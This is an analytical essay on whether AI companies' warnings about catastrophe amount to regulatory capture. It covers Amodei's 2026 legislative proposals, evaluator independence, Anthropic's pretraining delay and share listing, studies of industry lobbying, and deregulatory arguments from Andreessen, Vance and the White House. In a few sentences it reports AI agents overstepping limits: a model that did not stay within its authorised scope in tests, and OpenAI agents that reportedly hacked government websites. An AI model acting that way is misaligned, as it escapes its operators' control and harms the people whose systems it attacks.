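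According to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), Amodei considered two ways to control the pace of the whole industry. One would cap the computing power companies can use for AI research and development. The other, which he preferred, would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. He argued that the second option gives companies a direct reason to make models safer, while a cap only slows them down. His argument is sensible, but the choice also suits Anthropic. A cap would hurt the biggest spenders and let smaller developers gain on them, while safety standards favour a company that already employs many safety researchers.

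Amodei moved towards his critics on two other points. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas, "a federal floor, not a ceiling" as Parekh (2026) puts it in *AI*. That is a considerable change from the October draft. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that companies would also stay liable for harm they cause even if they had followed the new safety rules. Erickson had complained in September that Amodei's first essay ignored product liability, which grows as a product does more and would therefore cost Anthropic money. The November essay answers most of this complaint, which was one of his best. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was responding to its critics or to the election results.

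Some people on the left thought the plan did far too little. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban "superintelligent" AI, says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that AI "too powerful for humans to control" should be illegal. Amodei had written that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, because he believed that powerful AI could be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who pleaded with the companies, "Just please don't do the thing that's going to get us all killed," had already accused them of draining away the public's desire for action.

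### Audit costs and the choice of auditor

Erickson applies the argument about fixed compliance costs to audits. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If a law required every covered company to spend $200 million a year on evaluators, a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend a fifth of it on them. A smaller company should need fewer evaluators, and METR does not take money from AI companies. Even so, embedded evaluators could burden a mid-sized challenger much more than anything in SB 53.

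Erickson then names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose, but he also says that it made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily afford an audit. A safety standard that open-weight models can't meet would be a bigger problem for Meta. A critic who wants to show that the plan protects Anthropic from Meta would need to look at the tests for open models, but Amodei's outline leaves most of the details of those tests to legislators and regulators.

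Conrad Stosz, a former head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that already tests some frontier models, had a different objection. He noted that the companies were promising to write their own auditing rules and pick their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from the agency. He also wondered whether embedded evaluators could investigate thoroughly without losing their independence. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluation lab that has worked with several AI companies and would like more access to them, so he was not simply protecting a competitor's business. The reported contract with Accenture makes his worry more pressing, since a firm with $1 billion at stake has a strong reason to keep its client happy. METR's personal ties to Anthropic raise a related problem.

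Anthropic has only partly answered Stosz. Cimino said in October that the company was looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer tries evaluators until it finds a lenient one. In November Amodei proposed that the government do the mandatory testing itself or license others to do it. With licensed testers, a developer could still choose the most lenient one unless the government assigned one.

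### What the companies gave up

In 2023 Meredith Whittaker said that people who warned about AI could stop building it if they wanted to. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, which Altman called the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios. When the Associated Press asked in September what AI companies had to gain from their warnings, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

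OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that talked about danger only to sell its products would have had every reason to release the model and promote its power. But OpenAI had ordinary business reasons to be careful, because customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, and eight states soon asked a court to stop the company from testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

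TechRadar noted in mid-September that none of the companies supporting Amodei's proposal had named a model they would delay because of it. Anthropic had halted some cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. It had also released two new models that month, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic was more specific in its November announcement, which said it would postpone its next model's pretraining (the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the delay of at least six weeks to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had caused the delay. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and similar work, and was moving more than 100 others. Erickson estimates that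 the best closed models are about four months ahead of Meta's open ones. If Meta kept going at full speed, a six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead.

This is a real sacrifice, though a limited one. Anthropic continued its smaller experiments and kept selling its existing models. It had also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Its own 14-day waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require. A company might choose the shorter period because it fears losing ground to rivals that don't wait at all, or because it wants credit for restraint while giving up little.

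In February Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This makes it hard to believe that Anthropic would give up its competitive position for safety regardless of what others did.

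The February change is consistent with what Amodei says about the race, since a company that can't safely stop alone will want a law that binds everyone. But a company would also make that change if it wanted to drop a burdensome promise and then have the government impose the burden on its competitors. The delay in November is slight evidence against the second explanation, because no law required it and no competitor had to match it.

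The intrusions are better evidence of danger than anything the executives have said. Hugging Face, the victim, published an account of the attack on it, METR investigated that attack, and Transluce revealed that OpenAI agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. Amodei acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. It would be odd to accuse executives of inventing the risk of losing control of AI now that it has happened. But a company that has lost control of its own software benefits if people blame AI in general rather than the company. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the companies are more comfortable talking about threats to humanity than about data centres, surveillance, military uses and uncontrolled hacking.

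### The share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Critics had been connecting the planned sale to the warnings since September. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf argued that the industry should not police itself, and his argument did not depend on whether Amodei was sincere.

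Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the big AI companies were "creating a wall or a moat". He thought they were presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and for suppliers such as Nvidia and Google, which would leave smaller competitors short of money and computing power. That wouldn't depend on a regulator, so if he is right, the warnings could benefit the companies even if Congress never passes a law. His theory is closer to the charge of marketing by fear, aimed in this case at shareholders, than to the charge of regulatory capture.

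Anthropic also repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). A company trying only to raise its share price would prefer to leave such warnings out. However, American law requires companies to disclose serious risks when they sell shares, so Anthropic may have included the warnings more to comply with the law than out of conviction.

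Amodei announced the delay and asked for a stricter law after the offering, when he no longer needed to attract buyers. If the warnings had been only a sales pitch, he would have had less reason to continue them. But he and his colleagues presumably still own many shares, and the price rose 5% on the day he published the second essay. One day's trading after a volatile first week is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost them much. Anthropic has said it will postpone pretraining again if its safeguards are not good enough in January. By then its new shareholders will be waiting for the next model, and a second delay could cost the company more than the first.

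## What studies of industry influence on AI policy have found

Some researchers have looked for patterns across AI policy as a whole, rather than at individual proposals such as OpenAI's licence, SB 1047 and Anthropic's slowdown. They mostly describe companies avoiding or weakening rules, and pay much less attention to the idea that companies frighten lawmakers into passing strict ones.

*AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (Thomas Metcalf, 2025), cited by Dickinson, gives three good reasons to expect AI rules to be vulnerable to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and resources are concentrated in a few hands. A regulator that can't test a frontier model has to rely on what its developer discloses. The developer could use that advantage to argue for a standard that only it can meet, or that no standard is needed yet. Metcalf's conditions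 therefore make capture more likely, but we can't predict from them which kind to expect.

### What policy experts feared

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews with people who work on AI policy, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Kevin Wei, then a fellow at the research organisation RAND, conducted them in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff and grantmakers. Four of the interviews were in Britain and the European Union. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI.

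Most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, and rules that move duties from a model's developers to the businesses that use it. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it was happening. An executive at a think tank thought AI developers had no interest yet in creating regulatory barriers to entry, because they had not managed to commercialise their products. An economist said such barriers were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

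The executive's reason is less convincing now that the leading developers earn billions of dollars a year. The economist's reason still holds for most start-ups, because training costs keep them out with or without a law. It doesn't hold for Meta or DeepSeek, which can afford training but might be unable to meet a safety standard written for closed models.

The former congressional staffer came closer to the effect claim, suggesting that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law to avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. The following year, critics made much the same point about Anthropic's support for SB 53.

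Seventeen interviews can show which worries are common among people like these, but not how often companies do what they worry about. The researchers found interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and personal referrals, so other specialists might have answered differently. The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047. Someone who believes the network claim might discount the study because Coefficient Giving has funded a programme at RAND, though some interviewees were concerned that voluntary plans such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were setting the agenda for regulation.

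Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy had already been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against assuming that it has. They also question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture, citing Andreessen and LeCun among others. Their interviewees disagreed about what regulation should achieve, naming 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging capture to start from a definite model of the public interest, and these answers suggest that it would be hard to get specialists to accept one.

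### The channels of influence

Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways in which companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering debate towards some problems, standards or measurements and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels |
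| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research, or supplying the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models and training data, or releasing only flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence over journalists and what they publish |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, speaking invitations and other favours |
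| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more material than they can assess |

Staff moving between government and industry came up in three to six interviews, as did several less tangible channels, such as personal relationships. The counts measure how many interviewees thought a channel was important, so they don't show that agenda-setting changes more laws than donations do. Showing interviewees a list may also have reminded them of channels they wouldn't otherwise have thought of.

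Catastrophe warnings could count as agenda-setting. An expert at a British think tank described companies holding workshops where they frame the question of which harms matter most. But the arguments that interviewees reported hearing from companies were mainly for less regulation: America must win an arms race with China, more safety means less innovation, and open-source software drives economic growth. One researcher described executives claiming that engineers who really understand AI aren't afraid of it. They were using their technical standing to calm officials, the opposite of what Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing.

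The former congressional staffer said that companies can support people who already hold views that suit them, instead of paying people to change their views. The same is probably true of Coefficient and its grantees. The staffer also said that more technical expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation, whereas critics of the Horizon fellowships had feared that AI specialists would push Congress towards licensing. This is one person's impression, but it is based on experience working in Congress.

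### The arguments companies use

Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and the sponsorship of research, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. In 49 of the articles, they also found narratives that served to justify what the companies or officials were doing, which they sorted into 11 types. The most common was the claim that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Twelve articles contained appeals to competitiveness, and seven contained complaints that rules were unclear or inconsistent.

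None of the 11 types is a warning of catastrophe. The rarer types include arguments that lawmakers don't understand the technology, that companies can regulate themselves, and that innovation should come before regulation. This is some evidence against the charge, because the sample could have included such warnings. Part of the sample dates from between October 2023 and February 2024, when Britain held the first global AI summit and LeCun made his accusation.

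The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the researchers set out to find companies resisting regulation, so they were likely to find mostly arguments against it. Their list of mechanisms includes playing down the risks of AI but not exaggerating them. A coder who suspected an executive of inventing a danger would have had to record it under a category such as "hyping technologies" or "ethics washing".

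The counts are also shaky. Two team members read each article independently. Before comparing notes, they had recorded exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for 44, and none in common for 35. Each pair then discussed their differences and dropped any instance they couldn't agree on. Discussion corrects careless mistakes, but the readers disagreed so often at first that another team using the same list could easily have reached a different total.

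The choice of articles also affected the results. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and the team had built that collection around regulation and capture. The other 75 came from a search of news coverage, which the team narrowed to Reuters because of its reputation for reliability. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, so the combined percentages depend heavily on how many articles the team took from each group.

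Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Reuters may have biased their results and that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, but they still want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. In a public summary, they describe all 100 articles as dating from around four policy events, although according to the paper they selected only the Reuters articles that way.

### Safety as an argument against rules

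Companies may use safety to ask for lenient rules, even if they rarely use catastrophe to ask for strict ones. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 observation that people can reduce the burden of a law by avoiding it or by changing it. File-sharing programs such as Napster were a way to avoid copyright law. Lobbying is the usual way to change a law, but the paper argues that technical safety work can also serve this purpose. When companies develop their own tests for dangerous capabilities, they become the authorities on testing, and officials may settle for voluntary commitments based on those tests.

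One of their examples comes from Anthropic's response to SB 1047, in which Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of the science of evaluating AI was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the government in 2023 that evaluation practices were "nascent" and that official efforts should go into improving them. A company that warns of terrible risks but says nobody can yet measure them properly can argue for research funding and against binding rules.

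The argument may also be correct, since the tests were immature in 2024 and a law that fixed them in place could have done harm. Yew and Judge do not claim that the companies' safety methods fail or that the companies are lying about them. Their article shows how safety work could weaken regulation and gives examples of companies making the relevant arguments, but it doesn't measure whether any legislature changed its position. Their analysis also applies to the other side of the dispute. They list open-source releases, whose best-known advocates are Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, among the techniques companies use to win exemptions, partly by exploiting vague definitions of "open source".

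Yew and Judge both hold positions at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy helped to start. If Erickson's account of the network is right, we would expect them to help Anthropic, but they use Anthropic as an example of how companies resist oversight.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) analyses the rhetoric of two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Both essays are mainly about the benefits they expect from AI. Barkett finds that each executive concedes some risk but fits it into an optimistic story, and that each presents AI's arrival as inevitable and companies like his own as indispensable to it. Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett doesn't test how readers reacted to them. Still, both chief executives chose hope when they wrote at length for the general public, which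 critics who think fear is the companies' main message need to explain.

### Lobbyists and public comments

Companies lobby on AI much more than other groups do. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen that found the number of lobbyists working on AI issues rose 120% from 2022 to 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of the 2023 lobbyists. An interviewee at a European think tank told the researchers that 77% of the AI meetings senior European Commission officials registered in 2023 were with the industry.

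These figures are weak evidence of what the lobbyists wanted. Federal law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying each quarter and which bills they lobbied on, but not how they divided the spending between bills or which side they took. A filing that names a licensing bill would look much the same whether the company wanted the bill to pass or fail. OpenAI's and Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 are therefore better evidence of what they wanted than their federal spending.

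Comparing companies' total lobbying spending can also mislead. Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, antitrust and online safety, and Andreessen Horowitz has cryptocurrency investments to defend, so only part of their spending concerns AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have few interests outside AI. A larger total for Google would not show that it cares more about AI safety laws than Anthropic does.

Trade associations hide some of the companies' influence. A congressional staffer told Wei that these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company can therefore support a bill in its own name while paying dues to a group that fights it. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that publicly favour regulation are much less supportive in private, though part of their evidence is the TIME report on OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels.

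Companies also write to federal agencies, which usually have to invite comments before they make a rule. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies send officials more technical material than they can check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenters.

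Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except private individuals. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations about 1.7 times as many. Trade associations cited laws and court cases especially often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies draw on their own experience and leave the legal arguments to their trade associations.

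This is decent evidence that companies don't overwhelm regulators with research, but it doesn't show that regulators ignore companies, since an official may pay more attention to an unsupported claim from OpenAI than to a long bibliography from someone else. Tran and colleagues couldn't test this because many of the proposals had not yet led to a rule. They also did not record what commenters asked for or whether anyone warned of catastrophe. They left out more than 10,000 comments of less than two pages, most of them from individuals, so their sample represents organised groups better than the public.

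Universities' own research made up 40% of the research works they cited, compared with 16% for businesses, although the paper's discussion says businesses refer to their own research most often. Of the businesses' citations of their own work, 64% were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. A regulator who relied on those papers would be trusting the company's own judgement of its work, though the 64% figure is based on only 117 citations.

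Studies of other federal rules give mixed results on whether comments matter. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the comment did not change the binding text. Love thinks agencies often mention comments to protect themselves in court, so a reference to a company's comment isn't proof that the company got its way.

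### How researchers could test the charge

None of these studies measures whether warnings of catastrophe produce rules that raise established companies' profits. A study that did would need to estimate two things: how much a warning changes the chance that a rule passes, and how much the rule would be worth to the company. If p₀ is the chance without the warning, p₁ the chance with it, and G the company's gain from the rule, then the warning is worth

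(p₁ − p₀) × G.

If a warning raises the chance of a licensing law from 10% to 15%, and the law would be worth $2 billion to the company, the warning is worth $100 million. But if the law would cost the company more than it gained from weaker competition, a persuasive warning would lose the company money. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 suggests that it expected a net loss from that bill.

The effect of a warning is hard to estimate from past events, because the same incident can cause both the warning and the law. The attack on Hugging Face gave Amodei a reason to write his essay and legislators a reason to regulate, even if none of them had read the essay. An experiment could separate the warning's effect from the incident's. Researchers could give several hundred legislative staff the same description of AI's risks and benefits, then randomly assign them to read a warning from an AI executive,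 the same warning from a scientist with no ties to the industry, or no warning. Everyone would then rate a licensing law, a disclosure law and a law that made developers liable for harm.

The charge would be stronger if the executive's warning mainly increased support for licensing. If it increased support for liability just as much, warning people would be a risky way for a company to seek protection. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments came closest to this design, but they measured what the public worried about, not which laws officials would support. Staff might also answer a survey differently than they would advise a senator during a real vote.

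Researchers could also collect every letter companies have written about state AI bills and list the requested changes. Coders who didn't know which company had asked for a change would judge whether it favoured large, small or open-weight developers. The researchers could then see which requests the legislatures accepted. Anthropic's July 2024 letter would be a useful mixed case, because the company asked for less enforcement but also for a minimum that kept small developers out of the law. Some changes would have happened without any letter, so the study would need to compare these bills with similar ones on which no company had commented.

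Economists often use share prices to estimate what a rule is worth to a company. When news about a bill surprises investors, they compare the change in the company's share price with the change they would have expected from the market that day. If a law would raise a developer's value by 4% and investors see a 60% chance of a veto, the price should already include 40% of the gain, or about 1.6%, so a veto should lower it by roughly that much. Ordinary daily trading could easily hide a change that small, so researchers would need to study many bills. They would also need to track competitors' shares. If the law was a barrier to entry, a veto should lower the leader's shares and raise its challengers', but if the law only added costs, a veto should raise both.

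Until recently, researchers could learn little from how AI companies' share prices reacted to safety laws. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, and Google and Meta earn so much from advertising that a safety law would barely affect their share prices. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gives researchers one company whose value depends almost entirely on AI, but many of the start-ups that a barrier to entry would hurt are still private. To study the effect on those, researchers would have to count how many new developers enter the market and track what customers pay before and after a law takes effect. A fair comparison group would be hard to find, because a developer in Texas that sells to Californians may have to obey California's law too.

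## How the charge entered the case for deregulation

Investors and politicians cited regulatory capture to argue against AI regulation long before researchers had a good way to measure it. They usually gave other reasons too, such as competition with China, compliance costs and confusion from conflicting state laws. Someone who accepts those reasons would oppose most AI rules even if no company had asked for them. Their texts therefore differ a great deal in how much they depend on the claim about capture.

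### The Little Tech agenda

On 5 July 2024, while their firm was fighting SB 1047, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz published a political manifesto, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). "Little Tech" is their term for start-ups. They promise to support politicians who help start-ups and oppose those who don't, regardless of party. They argue that successful start-ups grow into incumbents and then "seek regulatory capture", which they describe as "a wall of laws and regulations" that newcomers can't climb.

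This is a general form of the effect claim. The manifesto discusses AI only briefly, as an industry that the two men think regulators are about to harass and as a technology that could revive American factories and weapons makers. It does not mention catastrophe warnings or AI companies that ask for rules. Its complaints range from the treatment of cryptocurrency companies to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which the two men say would kill the venture capital industry.

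They also complain that regulators stop large companies from buying start-ups, which is hard to reconcile with their worry about incumbents. A start-up that Google buys no longer competes with Google, though the sale rewards its founders and the venture capitalists who backed it. The firm also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, which are large companies.

Andreessen had used the argument long before anyone applied it to AI, so he clearly didn't invent it to attack AI companies. In a December 2014 tweet, reproduced in a16z's *How 'Regulatory Capture' Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers* (2014), he called Utah's attempt to ban Zenefits a "classic example of regulatory capture". Zenefits gave employers free personnel software and earned commissions on the insurance they bought through it, which threatened traditional brokers. But Andreessen's firm had invested in Zenefits, so in both 2014 and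 2024 he alleged capture over a rule that threatened his investments.

Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, makes a narrower case. He told Lawfare that compliance costs affect large and small companies differently, and that the firm wasn't asking for special favours for small ones. He had worked at Meta for more than eight years, so he knows how a large company handles such costs. He is right about the costs, but the difference supports exempting small developers, as SB 53 later did, at least as well as it supports having no rule.

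The manifesto may have been influential. A commentator in Broadband Breakfast advised anyone trying to predict Trump's second term to study it more closely than anything Trump or his campaign had said. Trump adopted many of its positions, though he could have reached them without it.

### Vance in the Senate and in Paris

Six days after the manifesto appeared, JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, made a similar argument about AI at a Commerce Committee hearing. According to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing on Protecting Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, he worried that chatbots could help predators reach children, but also that such concerns were being used to justify rules that would entrench incumbents. He said chief executives often "come and talk about the terrible safety dangers of this new technology". He feared that if Congress acted "under duress from the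 current incumbents", the law would benefit them and not consumers.

Vance put this to Morgan Reed, the president of ACT, a trade group for app developers. Reed said companies with large compliance resources normally behave this way. He later told Senator Eric Schmitt that if a federal agency licensed large language models, the companies able to get licences would be ones worth trillions of dollars. Schmitt alleged an "unholy alliance" between the Biden administration and big technology companies. None of the three named a company that had asked for a particular bill. Reed's group presents itself as a voice for small developers, but it has received much of its money from Apple.

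Another witness, the law professor Ryan Calo, proposed to address the problem of cost differently, through a tiered system with stricter and more detailed rules for Google, Meta and Amazon than for small businesses. Vance said one benefit of the federal system was that Congress could learn from the states' good and bad laws before imposing a national one. That is a reason to let states experiment with AI laws, but the administration he joined would try to stop such experiments.

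Vance had backers in the industry. The investor Peter Thiel gave $15 million to his 2022 Senate campaign, and Thiel and David Sacks reportedly helped persuade Trump to choose him as a running mate (*Fortune*, 2024). Andreessen and Horowitz supported the ticket. *Fortune* noted that many of these investors held cryptocurrency and disliked the Biden administration's antitrust policy, so they stood to gain from more than changes in AI policy. Vance had been a venture capitalist himself and may already have agreed with them.

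As vice president, JD Vance made the argument twice at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). Near the start of his speech, he said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Later he said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation very often already had "an incumbent advantage in the market". He added that when "a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations", leaders should ask whom the regulation would benefit.

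That is a good question, but he didn't try to answer it for any particular company or rule. The longer passage takes up about 80 of the speech's nearly 2,400 words and falls outside the four main points he listed: American leadership, the danger of excessive regulation, freedom from ideological bias, and jobs.

His best evidence was the cost of the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, which he said left smaller firms with endless legal bills and led some to block European users. But large American technology companies had lobbied hard against the law before it passed, so it is a poor example of incumbents getting a rule they asked for, though it may well have helped them in the end, as the effect claim would predict.

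Vance's supporters disagreed about which part of the speech mattered most. From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally* treats the longer passage as the speech's high point and connects it to AI companies' supposed collusion in spreading a "Doomsayer" narrative. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes the short remark on incumbents but omits the longer passage, and gives more weight to the invitation to Europe to change course. Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025) attributes R Street's response to Adam Thierer, a senior fellow there. Vance did not say the dangers were invented. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) reports that he told the audience that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

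### The AI Action Plan

That July, the White House made the argument part of official policy in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Sacks, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios signed its introduction, which quotes Vance's remark that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". They add that this is why Trump rescinded the Biden administration's actions on his first day. They presumably meant that Trump already had the same idea, since Vance spoke three weeks later.

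They don't develop the point. In discussing state laws, the plan cites red tape and America's need to lead the world, and doesn't mention incumbents. It tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they hand out money, and to limit funding if those rules might make the funding less effective, though it also says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws".

The plan helps newcomers most directly through measures that have little to do with safety rules. It encourages open-weight models, because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed developer. It also proposes improving the financial market for computing power, because companies that want a large amount must often sign long contracts that many start-ups can't afford. These measures would lower a challenger's costs whether or not any incumbent had lobbied for regulation.

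Sacks and his co-signatories also promise to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", and the plan includes work on evaluating frontier models for dangers to national security. An administration that thought the warnings were only a commercial trick would have had no reason to fund this work.

### The attempts to stop state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. Supporters of the ban mostly warned about a patchwork of state laws and losing to China, and the provision contained no argument about capture.

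The capture argument would have been a poor justification for the ban. A legislator worried about barriers to entry could have blocked just the state laws that required licences or imposed heavy costs on small developers. The proposed ban would also have covered laws that exempted small developers and bound only the largest, which cost incumbents the most. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban. Vance's question about massive incumbents applies equally when they ask for no regulation.

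On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had briefly agreed to a compromise, said it could let big technology companies go on exploiting children, artists and conservatives. The margin overstates the opposition, because senators who had supported the ban, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

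Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so in an order of 11 December 2025 he told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose some broadband funding.

Trump argued in the order that fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He also argued that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. The remark about start-ups is the closest he came to the effect claim. He didn't accuse any company of seeking the state laws, although Sacks, his main adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of that two months earlier. The order exempted child-safety laws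 from its proposal for federal preemption.

### Thierer, R Street and Ball

The idea of a moratorium was at least a year old. Thierer (2024) recommended a "learning period" moratorium to Congress's Joint Economic Committee that June. He argued that AI would raise growth and productivity, and that a light-handed policy would strengthen America's position abroad. Regulatory capture was not among his three main points, although he had published a collection of scholars' findings on it in 2010. His 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* had already argued that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking a regulator first.

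R Street relies on the capture argument much more heavily in its essay on bootleggers and Baptists. Because it thinks safety rules are likely to end up serving incumbents, it recommends "private ordering", in which competing private bodies write and enforce rules. It argues that a body that failed to give users credible assurances would lose customers, and that private bodies can fit their rules to particular kinds of model, which would be difficult under a single federal framework.

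Its examples are less reassuring than it suggests. One is credit-rating agencies, which before 2008 gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and which were paid by the banks that issued those securities. Another is the Partnership on AI, a standard-setting group that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. Private rule-makers can depend on incumbents too, and they don't answer to voters. Competition among them helps only if users can tell a strict body from a lenient one, and because the catastrophes at issue are rare, a lenient body could keep a good record for years.

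Ball's April 2025 proposal combines private rules with public supervision. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers that chose to join and met a body's heightened standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball thinks a single government regulator would be a poor choice for reasons of "practicality and political economy". In his view, AI changes faster than an agency can, and the political economy concerns include the danger of capture.

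Unlike Andreessen, Ball thinks the danger is real. He writes that even free societies have a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse of new capabilities, and he would start with frontier companies. So he uses the charge of capture to argue about who should regulate, not whether anyone should. He joined the White House the same month and helped draft the AI Action Plan.

Ball's proposal is also vulnerable to capture. Protection from lawsuits is a valuable favour, and the developers with the most customers would gain most from it. Developers could also look for the most lenient body, as Cimino feared they would with evaluators. Ball anticipates this and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but these work only if the government can recognise a lenient body and is willing to act against it.

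### How much the argument contributed

The table compares these texts. The last column is a judgement about whether someone who rejected the capture argument could still reach the text's conclusion from its other reasons.

| Text | Use of the capture argument | Other main reasons | Conclusion stands without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little Tech agenda | Central, but not about AI safety | Growth, taxes, national strength | Partly |
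| Vance's Paris speech | Two short passages | American leadership, growth, free speech, jobs | Yes |
| AI Action Plan | One quotation in the introduction | Global leadership, red tape | Yes |
| Proposed ban on state laws | None in its text | Conflicting laws and China, according to supporters | Yes |
| December 2025 order | None, though it mentions burdens on start-ups | Conflicting laws, ideological bias | Yes |
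| Thierer's testimony | Not among his main points | Growth, global competition | Yes |
| Ball's proposal | One reason to avoid a central regulator | Speed of technical change | Mostly |
| R Street's essay | Central | Private bodies' knowledge and incentives | Partly |

The charge matters most in essays by investors and think tanks, and least in the documents meant to change the law. Most of the people involved had favoured light regulation before 2023, and the charge gave them another reason to. That doesn't make it false, but refuting it would probably change few of their minds.

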